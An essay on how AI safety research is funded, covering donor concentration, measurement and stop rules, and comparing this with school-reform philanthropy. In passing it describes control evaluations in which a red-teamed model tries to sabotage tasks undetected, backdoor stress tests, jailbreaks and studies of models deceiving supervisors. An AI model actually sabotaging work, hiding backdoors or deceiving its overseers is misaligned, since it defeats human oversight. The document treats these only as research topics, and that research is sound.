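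One funder is trying to pay for adoption. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, which would look for security problems before a model's release. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the prize among the fund's open programmes. The prize is small compared with the value of the companies, since Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. It might pay for arranging an inspection, but it is unlikely to persuade a reluctant company to allow one.

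Governments may also discount advice because of who paid for it. Coefficient Giving advises European policy groups to find European donors and conservative groups to find conservative ones. School funders faced a similar problem with districts and unions, though they could offer districts money in return.

### Who pays for the field

Teachers in the partnership sites would still have had jobs if the Gates Foundation had left, which made it easier for them to resist. Many AI safety researchers work for organisations that depend on grants, most of which come from very few donors.

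Manifund, a platform for small grants, estimates what each of 13 funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table shows each funder's share of the listed total, which is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
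| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven others | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

These figures are rough. Some money appears twice because listed funders give to one another, and the list leaves out governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving counts its 2025 commitments differently in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), reporting $351 million for technical safety, security and training new people. That lower figure would still make its share about 69 percent.

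There are fewer separate donors than funders. Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion of its 2026 grants for AI work to come from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Moskovitz also became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and supplied $29 million of its $63 million. Applicants whom Coefficient Giving rejects can still apply to that fund, but almost half the money in its main round now comes from the same family.

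Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group caps one donor at half its budget, that donor can give at most one dollar for each dollar from others. But the groups cannot all stay under such a cap if one funder supplies most of the money. When one funder supplies 72 percent of the total, it also supplies 72 percent of the average grantee's budget, weighted by size, and even at 54 percent some groups must depend on it for more than half. Only money from outside the list, such as government grants, can change that.

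FAR.AI, a research group, comes closest to what grantees want. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the group's commitments in 2025. One is Coefficient Giving, and another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has received support from Coefficient Giving.

### Whether dependence makes people agree

A teacher who disliked the Gates plan could keep quiet and wait for it to pass, but a researcher who thinks the main funder's theory is wrong has more to lose. In Education Next, Frederick Hess describes how grantees soften their opinions to please foundations. If he is right, we should expect more of this in AI safety than in education, where researchers had many other sources of income.

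The evidence that funders penalise applicants for their views is anecdotal. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended to a researcher, over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund did not present this as punishment for a view about AI safety, and a donor may decline to support someone whose conduct it finds offensive. Other applicants may still conclude that they could lose a grant over what they say in public. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organisation. Funders reject most applicants, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of this.

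Researchers may speak less freely about a grant they are about to apply for, but there is also plenty of open criticism. Commenters on the May 2026 post about grantmakers told Coefficient Giving that its hiring was unclear, that its standards might be inconsistent and that it might care too much about prestige. Transformer published a long article on the danger of groupthink in AI philanthropy and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

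Concentrated funding does harm even when everyone speaks freely, because one funder's judgement decides what work gets done. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists work that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding or had judged not worth the cost, including most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Its author adds that Open Philanthropy "is not infallible". A researcher in one of these areas needs a much smaller funder to disagree with Open Philanthropy and pay for the work.

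Coefficient Giving says it made a mistake in being slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for such work. That fund gave about $15 million in 2025, so it could cover only a small part of what Coefficient Giving, the larger funder, had missed.

A field that relies on a few donors can also lose its money suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, non-profits that had counted on grants promised by its foundation's Future Fund did not receive them.

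New donors may soon reduce Coefficient Giving's share. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to Stan. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Transformer had put those pledges at about $38 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At $1.5 trillion they would be worth about $150 billion, though new shares will have diluted the founders' stakes somewhat. AI safety will get only part of this money, alongside causes such as global health.

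This money would shift the field from depending on one couple to depending on the companies it studies. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the companies' share prices. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may also hesitate to fund people who want Anthropic to slow down.

Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants cannot raise the value of its own holdings. Neither rule helps a researcher whose only available donors work at the company she wants to criticise.

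### What counts as a result

The school foundations learned from state test scores and graduation records that they had failed. People disputed the quality of the tests, but few would have called a reform successful if it left both scores and graduation rates unchanged. AI safety funders, by contrast, mostly want to prevent disasters that have not happened, and nobody can count the disasters a grant prevented.

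Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports different kinds of results for different causes. It credits the funder's global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives and its farm animal grants with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals. For AI safety, it says that the funder "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work.

Its 2025 appeal to other donors is more specific. Besides Cybench, it mentions that newspapers and the British government cite data from Epoch AI, a research group. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has trained more than 4,500 people. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Outsiders can check some of these claims, but all of them concern early steps in a theory of change. Chicago's Annenberg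 schools also made progress on an early step, but their pupils made no extra gains.

The amount of money given is an even earlier step. In its September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says its goal is not to move money, but treats the figures as a sign that it is finding more good opportunities. The same figures could equally mean that it has lowered its standards or decides faster, so a reader has to trust the funder's judgement of each grant.

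Some research does have a usable outcome. If Redwood designs a safeguard against models that try to get around it, researchers can have models try to evade it and record how often they succeed. The success rate measures how well the safeguard worked against the models tested. It cannot be combined with the results of a training course or a policy paper into a figure for how much safer AI has become.

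School funders with a common measure had to worry that teachers would teach to the test. AI safety funders have no such measure, so they largely avoid that problem, but they also lose a way to find their mistakes. Coefficient Giving's staff say they have learned from watching which grants had an impact and from private information about grantees. This may be good evidence, but the Gates Foundation's staff also believed in their programmes, and it took public data they did not control to show they were wrong.

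### Who the comparison group would be

New York's admission lotteries let MDRC estimate the small schools' effect on students. A funder that wants to know whether its grants have made AI safer has no comparison group, because it can't observe the same companies without the grants.

Funders can still make comparisons at a smaller scale, among people and projects, though published figures often leave them out. The MATS figure of 80 percent, for example, has no comparison group. The programme admits between 4 and 7 percent of applicants, all of whom want to work in AI safety, and the best of them might have entered the field without it. If 60 percent of equally strong applicants who missed a place entered the field anyway, MATS would have raised the share by 20 percentage points. If 75 percent did, it would have raised the share by five.

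A lottery among endorsed applicants would let a funder measure what its grants achieve, but a small round would detect only large effects. In July 2026 the funding project grantmaking.ai finished giving $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, of which reviewers had endorsed 91. If it had drawn the 33 at random from those 91, the other 58 would have been a comparison group. If half the projects were still active a year later, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 11 percentage points, so only a gap of more than about 22 points would be distinguishable from chance. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, and a lottery on that scale could detect much smaller effects.

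As in New York, some applicants who lost the lottery would get what they wanted elsewhere. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools several donors' money, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Even a perfect lottery would only show whether grants start careers and keep projects going, not whether those careers and projects reduce the risk from AI.

### Who pays for a null result

Pupils can't repeat the years they spend in a school reform, even if it has no effect or harms them. The teacher partnerships probably harmed some pupils in the early years. A school funder therefore needs better evidence before expanding a programme than before trying one.

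A research project that finds nothing can be worth what it cost. If a method for detecting deception in AI models fails a careful test, other researchers need not spend two years on it, and companies know not to rely on it. But the researchers have to publish the failure, and the test has to be good enough to show success if the method works. When an evaluation doesn't find a dangerous ability, the model may be safe, or the evaluators may have asked the wrong questions. If they asked the wrong questions and a company releases the model, the public is exposed to a danger the evaluation missed.

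Researchers also need to believe that publishing a null result will not hurt them, and Hess's experience with his voucher study would give them reason to doubt it. Coefficient Giving reasonably wants to expand its best-performing grantees, but in research it is hard to tell a group that did poor work from a good group that found its idea was wrong. If funders confuse the two, researchers will avoid risky questions or keep quiet about null results.

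Much of the field's money pays for something other than research, and the lesson from schools applies almost fully to that spending. BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who leave other careers for AI safety or biosecurity. If the jobs do not appear, those people lose income and time, as teachers and pupils did in a failed reform. A policy group that wins a bad law harms people who never heard of the grant.

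### Evidence that arrives too late

New York's finding on four-year degrees took about 20 years, but cities can still act on it because teenagers starting high school today are much like those who started in 2005.

AI systems change much faster than pupils do. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a sixteenfold increase in about 15 months. The comparison is approximate, because METR revised some estimates in between and considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Coefficient Giving noted in its chief executive's letter that models were outgrowing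 METR's tasks.

AI safety researchers have to wait for evidence, as school researchers did, but they also have to worry that it will be about systems nobody uses any more. A two-year study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that began when the model came out would still be running, and the newest models can already do far longer tasks. The results might still apply to newer models, especially if they concern how models learn in general, but someone would have to check.

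Coefficient Giving now makes grant decisions faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Speed makes sense if advanced AI could arrive within a few years, which the funder thinks is possible. But it leaves less time to look for reasons a plan might fail, a step the Gates Foundation skipped before it paid for conversion schools.

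Some grants take a long time to show their value, even when the funder decides quickly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS, then a side project run by a few students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. A rule that ended grants without strong results after two years might have ended this one.

### The argument that the schools are a bad guide

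Field builders can reply that letting others propose the ideas, the main lesson critics draw from the schools, does not suit a young field. The Annenberg project in Chicago had plenty of proposals to choose from because the city already had hundreds of schools and dozens of reform groups. A funder who waited for applications in AI safety would have received few, since Coefficient Giving says that talent and a clear strategy were both scarce when it began funding the field.

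Other accounts support this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in 2021. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a late-2025 forum post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, argues that most of the useful work still has no major project behind it because nobody promising applies to do it. The gaps include tools for verifying international AI treaties, better reporting of AI incidents, and policy advice in many neglected countries. The funder responds by outlining a project, recruiting a founder, and persuading that person to take the money. The founder can then reshape the project.

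The shortage has eased since 2021, at least in numbers. Mowshowitz found plenty of good applications in 2024 and even more in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 115 grants in its 2026 main round, and a small fund for research on corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, chose eight of more than 100 applicants. In a comment on the May 2026 post, someone who has helped choose that fund's grants named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers when it could pay them more.

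The post's author replied that some groups were trying to diversify their donors, some could use the money well but not well enough to beat other grants, and some were waiting for staff to review them. He also said that finding a gap and recruiting someone to fill it takes far more time than answering applications. To make time for it, his team had closed one of its open calls. So the funder has too few applicants for particular projects and more general applications than it can review. Active grantmaking can deal with the shortage of applicants, but here it made the review problem worse.

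Many of the partners that won grants in Chicago were new to the work, which suggests another reason to be cautious about counting applicants. A new research field may also attract many people before enough of them know how to do the work. Recruiting an experienced founder could avoid this problem if the funder can recognise one.

A deeper objection to the comparison is that successes spread more easily in research than in schooling. Each new school has to recruit its own staff and win over its own families, so a success in New York does little for pupils in Memphis. Research produces knowledge that others can copy. One good school out of 20 helps perhaps 400 pupils, but if one research project in 20 finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it, and the 19 failures matter much less.

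This argument is strong and justifies accepting a much higher failure rate in research than in schools, but it depends on the projects failing for different reasons. If each of 20 projects has an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 20 rest on the same assumption, they will all fail if it is wrong, so the chance that any succeeds may be little better than 5 percent.

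A single large funder therefore has to create variety deliberately. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its bets. He also warns against the "strategic funder" trap of thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". But Coefficient Giving is also making larger bets. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about two and a half times the total of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 115 grants. Irving's researchers may pursue many ideas with the money, but a single organisation will decide which ones.

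## Planning an AI safety research programme in light of these cases

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research. The funder had chosen the topics, much as the Gates Foundation chose small schools, and it faced the same decisions about how much to prescribe, what to test and when to stop. Because it published its topics, its reasons and some of its doubts, outsiders can compare its approach with the lessons of the school cases.

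### What the funder asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, which staff had chosen in consultation with technical advisers. Every project had to study large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, or produce findings that might apply to them. Staff marked eight areas as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar.

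| Group of areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar | What a project might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Attack a model's safeguards to find where they fail |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Find out when a model pretends, during training, to share its developers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Use a model's internal activity to predict or change its behaviour |
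| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to turn up in tests |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Propose an entirely new way to make far more capable systems safe |

Open Philanthropy (2025) also published a guide to the areas, with links to hundreds of papers, about a hundred example projects, and conditions that proposals had to meet. The conditions for **control evaluations**, one of the favourites, show how much staff prescribed. A control evaluation is a contest in which a red team makes an AI model try to sabotage a useful task without anyone noticing, and a blue team builds safeguards that should catch the sabotage and still let the task get done. Proposals had to include both teams and use tasks similar to valuable real work in which a malicious model could do harm. Applicants could design the rest of the contest, including what counted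 as winning.

Applicants also chose the size and form of the grant. Most grants were to fall between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Applicants first sent a 300-word outline. Staff expected to answer it within two weeks and aimed to decide on a full proposal about two months after receiving it. The call closed in April 2025, though staff kept considering some proposals into the autumn.

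Coefficient Giving has given three main reasons for naming topics. First, staff thought the field already had promising lines of research, and the funder says that by early 2025 progress depended mainly on money and people. A list can send new people to the work that needs them. Second, staff hoped to attract researchers who had barely thought about AI safety, and they wrote the guide partly as an introduction for them. Third, they admitted that the list favoured areas their evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important problems. This is a partial defence, because people judge proposals better in a field they understand, but a good topic that nobody on the staff understood had little chance of reaching the list.

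In March 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that the call had helped raise its giving for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Those totals cover everything the team funded. The planned $40 million would account for a little over a third of the increase, so either the team spent much more than planned on the call or most of the growth came from other grants. Some grantees have announced their awards. Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) reproduces a college notice that Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants under the call.

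The funder had described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding, and demand seems to have been high. Whether the research has made AI safer is a separate question. Projects could run for up to two years, so some will report in 2027.

### Write the plan as claims that could prove false

Staff explained the call with two worries. AI systems that match human experts might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and the safety methods that work on such systems might fail on more capable ones. These worries explain why the topics matter, but they leave out the steps between a grant and a safer system. A funder can write those steps down as separate claims, as the Gates Foundation did for its teacher programme, and add what evidence would count against each one. For control evaluations, the chain might have four links:

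1. A red team can make a model attack about as cleverly as a model that really meant to sabotage its developers.
2. Safeguards that stop one model also stop the next one, perhaps after small changes.
3. AI companies adopt the safeguards, although they cost money and slow the system down.
4. In use, the safeguards stop sabotage that would have done serious harm.

If a new red team finds a much better attack when given a month, the earlier attacks were too weak to prove anything about the safeguards. If the safeguards catch nine in ten attempts by one model but five in ten by its successor, researchers will have to rebuild them with every release. Evidence on adoption takes longer to gather, and evidence on prevented harm may never be available.

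Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for AI, but its staff can write one for each area before the research begins and correct it as results arrive. A funder could object that this is false precision, because the first versions will be wrong in places. For some areas staff will struggle to write one, which is useful to know early. If nobody can name a finding that would make the funder drop an area, the area is probably on the list because people like it.

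The 2025 programme did part of this. The guide contains at least one claim that researchers could test. For work on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules), staff wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. They excluded cases where it merely makes a mistake or misunderstands, because they expected mistakes to disappear as models improved. A researcher could test this by giving several generations of models the same tasks and counting the mistakes. If mistakes persisted, the exclusion would be keeping out important work.

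In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) adds that grantmaking staff practise making and tracking predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve. This is a good habit, but each prediction covers only one grant. Someone can correctly predict that a team will build a strong safeguard and learn nothing about whether companies will use it.

Other calls have made applicants do more of this thinking. Open Philanthropy judged proposals to its AI governance call partly on their theory of change. The UK AI Security Institute went further in the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, and that staff helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change before reviewers assessed the proposals. The help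 probably improved the proposals, though applicants may also have learned which theories the staff preferred.

### Test the first claims before paying for the rest

Suppose a funder puts all $40 million into control evaluations, and each of the four claims has a 70 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. If the funder spends everything at once, each success costs an average of $40 million ÷ 0.24, or about $167 million.

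The funder could instead begin with a $6 million trial of the first two claims. It might pay six teams $500,000 each to build safeguards and another six the same amount to break them, then repeat the contest on a newer model. The funder would spend the other $34 million only if both claims held, which happens 49 percent of the time. Its average spending is 6 + 0.49 × 34, or about $22.7 million. The chance of success is still 24 percent, so each success costs about $94 million.

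Real trials are sometimes wrong. If this one rejects a good idea one time in five, the chance of success falls to 0.8 × 24, or 19 percent. Average spending also falls, to 6 + 0.8 × 0.49 × 34, or about $19.3 million, so the cost per success rises only to about $101 million. The last row of the table also assumes that the trial passes a bad idea one time in five.

| Plan | Average spending | Chance of success | Cost per success |
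|---|---|---|---|
| All $40 million at once | $40.0 million | 24% | $167 million |
| $6 million trial that is always right | $22.7 million | 24% | $94 million |
| Trial that rejects one good idea in five | $19.3 million | 19% | $101 million |
| Trial that also passes one bad idea in five | $22.8 million | 19% | $119 million |

Every version of the trial has a lower cost per success than spending everything at once. That is the right measure for a funder with a fixed budget and other good uses for the money it saves, but a funder with plenty of money should care more about the chance of success. If a success is worth *V* million dollars, spending everything at once is worth 0.24*V* − 40 on average, and the trial that rejects one good idea in five is worth 0.19*V* − 19.3. The trial is worth more only if *V* is below about 430. A funder who thinks reliable safeguards against sabotage would be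 worth billions should worry more about rejecting a good idea than about wasting $20 million.

Coefficient Giving is closer to this second kind of funder. A May 2026 post by one of its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A staged programme needs two rounds of decisions, so it saves money but uses more of the grantmakers' time, which is scarcer. But $34 million spent on a false premise also occupies dozens of researchers, who are scarce too. The case for a trial is therefore stronger when the second stage would employ many of the few people able to do the work.

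#### The cost of waiting

AI systems also change while a trial runs. The length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, rose about sixteenfold in 15 months, or about threefold in six months. Safeguards that passed a six-month trial might therefore face models that can complete tasks three times as long as the models first tested could.

The delay may make success less valuable. A trial that rejects one good idea in five still has a lower cost per unit of value than spending at once if a delayed success keeps more than about 60 percent of its value (101 ÷ 167). A funder with money to spare can accept a much smaller loss. If it values success at $1 billion, even a trial that is always right is not worth running once the delay reduces that value by more than about 7 percent, because the trial saves only $17 million.

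Coefficient Giving points to another drawback of delay. It thinks money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

A funder can keep much of the benefit of a trial and lose less time by starting the slowest parts of the second stage early. If it commits $10 million at once, for example to hire people who could work on several approaches, and holds back $24 million, its average spending is 16 + 0.49 × 24, or about $27.8 million. With an accurate trial, each success then costs about $116 million. Rapid progress also helps with one of the tests, because researchers checking whether safeguards carry over to the next model don't have to wait long for it.

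The 2025 programme assessed applicants in stages, asking for an outline and then a proposal, and set a higher bar for new organisations than for small projects. But its call did not make later funding depend on what the first grants found. Some grantees have been funded in stages anyway. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an existing grantee. For Resolution, the new organisation with the $160 million grant, it chose to "bet big from the start".

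A staged programme is in trouble if its second stage goes ahead whatever the trial found. Funders waste money on the trial if they promise the next grants, hire the staff and announce the expansion before the results come in, because they will not use the results.

### Keep some money for ideas outside the list

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas, but gave priority to research inside them and reserved no money for the rest. Having no reserve lets staff choose the best proposal each time. But a proposal outside the areas competes with work the staff already want, and they know less about its subject, so it may lose even when it is better.

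Reserving a fixed share of the budget, say 10 percent, protects such proposals. In a $40 million programme that is $4 million, or eight grants of $500,000. In a year with few strong proposals, the funder can carry the money over instead of making weak grants.

The funder's high bar for new ideas makes a reserve more important. One of the three areas with this warning was entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe. Staff may have expected many weak proposals there, since bold ideas are easy to write down and hard to judge. But they said in the call that all the approaches under discussion might be inadequate for such systems. If they were right, the funder most needed newcomers in an area where it had made entry hardest.

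The Alignment Project's grants show what researchers from other fields can contribute. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Their project would have been hard to place among the 21 areas.

A funder can also avoid setting a list of topics by letting someone else choose the projects. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to distribute, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists projects including one to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. FAR.AI said it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it lacked the staff to evaluate open applications. Nominators can ignore the funder's preferred topics, but this process excludes researchers none of them has heard of.

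A funder can find out whether its list of preferred topics is crowding out better ideas by asking successful applicants, after they have the money, what they would have proposed without the list. If many describe a different project, the list has steered capable people away from their own best ideas, and the next call should name fewer preferred topics.

### Use reviewers who can afford to disagree

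The staff who wrote the 2025 list also judged the proposals. They knew the subject and could decide quickly, and an applicant might well prefer a decision in two months to a more impartial one in eight. But it is hard for people to notice that a topic they chose was a bad one.

Outside reviewers help only if they can disagree safely. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of the grant money that Manifund counted for the field in 2025, so many qualified reviewers have its grants or hope for them. The funder did consult technical advisers, and its staff invited readers of a forum for AI safety researchers to comment on the priorities. More recently, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* has advertised a placement in which fellows may draft a section of a future call after reviewing the literature and collecting many outside views. MATS is itself a grantee. This broad consultation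 is welcome, but most of the people consulted probably work in the field that the funder pays for.

The UK AI Security Institute sent full proposals for the Alignment Project to expert reviewers and then to a moderation board. This spreads the decision among more people, but the project's funders could still influence it. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. A proposal to expose a weakness in one of these companies' products would be a good test of the board's independence.

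Independent reviewers could review the list of research areas before the call opens, since having them read every proposal would slow the programme down. Three reviewers for each of 21 areas, each working for two days, would take 126 days. At $1,500 a day that is $189,000, less than half of one percent of $40 million. Some reviewers could come from neighbouring fields such as computer security and statistics, whose researchers have other sources of income. They would know less about AI safety, but they could tell whether an experiment could show what its designers claimed.

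If reviewers never recommend dropping an area, or the funder never follows such advice, the review has become a formality.

### Pay for replication and criticism

A funder that plans to build on a result should know whether another team can reproduce it. Replication is unglamorous, takes researchers away from new work, and in AI may involve a model that companies have already replaced. But a call for proposals encourages many researchers to build on the same few papers, so an error in one can spread through a whole area.

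Open Philanthropy funded criticism of safety methods. One of the areas it favoured was stress tests, in which researchers train a model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, then check whether standard methods can find or remove it. In the guide, staff describe how researchers built backdoors that survived safety training and how other teams then made progress in catching them. Staff also invited researchers to question studies in which models appeared to deceive their supervisors, for instance by testing whether the models were only playing a role. Those studies are part of the funder's own case that the problem is real.

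Exact replication had less encouragement. In replies to questions under the announcement, Open Philanthropy (2025) said that proposals commonly failed to distinguish the project clearly from earlier work. That is sensible advice for new research, but a replication is meant to resemble earlier work, so a careful applicant would not have proposed one.

A separate budget would fix this. Five percent of $40 million is $2 million, enough for 20 replications at $100,000 each. The funder could choose the papers that the most proposals rely on and ask each team to repeat the experiment on both the original model and a newer one, so that even a successful replication would provide new information. It could also pay one or two critics to argue publicly against the list as a whole. Their grants should be fixed in advance and non-renewable, since a critic hoping for a second grant has a reason to soften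 the criticism.

A funder should worry if a year passes without a failed replication. Either the field is unusually reliable, or researchers are not trying to replicate results or not reporting the failures.

### Tie the stop rule to when the evidence will arrive

The Gates Foundation ended its small schools grants before the lottery results appeared. A rule for when to stop funding research should therefore start from a timetable of when results are due. Projects under the 2025 call could last from six months to two years, so the funder could expect most of the evidence between early 2026 and the end of 2027. Late 2025 would have been too early to decide on the whole programme, but by 2028 staff should have enough results to do so.

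For control evaluations, staff might have written in 2025 that an independent red team would attack the three best safeguards at the end of 2026, using a model released after the blue teams finished. If more than 20 percent of sabotage attempts succeeded, the funder would make no new grants for safeguards of that design. If fewer than 5 percent did, it would double the budget. For results in between, it would pay for one more year and repeat the test. Someone who had not chosen the area would make the decision.

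A stop rule should apply to a line of research after enough projects have tried it, not to each project. The usual argument against stop rules is that the value of research comes from rare successes, and a funder who drops each disappointing project would drop some of those successes. EA Funds, which distributes donations to projects in several causes, expects most grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to yield little or nothing.

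Suppose a good line of research produces a clear success in one project out of ten. A funder who gives up if the first ten projects all fail would then abandon it 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 22 projects to bring that chance below 10 percent. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety averaged at most $785,000 in 2025, so 22 grants of that size would cost about $17 million.

The 2025 list covered too many areas for the funder to learn from failure. If the funder had divided $40 million equally among the 21 areas, each would have had about $1.9 million, enough for two or three average grants, and the funder would have learned almost nothing if those grants had failed. Chicago's Annenberg project similarly spread its money so thinly that it could hardly change a school. The funder could have chosen two areas and judged them by counting successes, or kept all 21 and relied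 on finer measures, such as the share of sabotage attempts a safeguard catches, which give useful information even when no project clearly succeeds.

Theoretical work needs a different rule. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to yield methods people can use. A rule that requires useful methods after two years would end such work. The funder can instead set a total sum and a distant review date, and accept that it must rely on judgement until then.

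Open Philanthropy published no stop rule with the 2025 call, and its decisions about two other programmes suggest that factors other than research results can determine when a programme ends. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance on 25 January 2026 to free staff time for active grantmaking. A month later it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had started its forecasting programme in 2024, and Berger had hoped that forecasts would help measure progress on risks where other signs are scarce. The notice on its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting gives no reason for winding down the fund. Both decisions may have been right, since a funder short of staff has to close something, but neither notice mentions evidence that the research had succeeded or failed.

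### Plan the exit before the first grant

Applicants to the forecasting call learned of the wind-down while their proposals were under review. The funder promised to finish evaluating them but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. Researchers who had arranged jobs or collaborators around the original sum were hurt by a decision they could not have foreseen.

A funder can reduce such costs by saying at the start how long the programme will last, how much notice it will give and what it will do with proposals already in hand. This limits the funder's freedom, and researchers may hesitate to move into a field when they know when the money will end. But the money will still end if the funder is vague about the date, and researchers will have to guess when.

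Larger grants make it harder for a funder to leave. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice what it gave Epoch AI over the previous four years. That is about $23 million a year, more than the whole AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave in 2025. If Epoch AI spends the money on staff and Coefficient Giving does not renew the grant, few other donors in the field could take over the payroll.

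Tapering a grant helps where other donors exist. Suppose a group needs $3 million a year and one funder pays all of it. If the grant ends all at once, the group has to replace the full $3 million immediately. If the funder instead pays $3 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $1 million in the third, the group has to find an extra $1 million each year, and learns by the second year whether anyone else values its work. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. A grantee is at risk when it has less than a year's money left, no other large donor, and no decision on renewal.

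One kind of grant in the 2025 call gave start-up money to academics opening new laboratories. A university normally pays its professors' salaries, so a laboratory that loses the grant may shrink without closing. New non-profit organisations have no such employer, so the funder should settle the length of the commitment, the notice period and how the funding will taper off in the first agreement, while the founders can still decide to stay in their current jobs.
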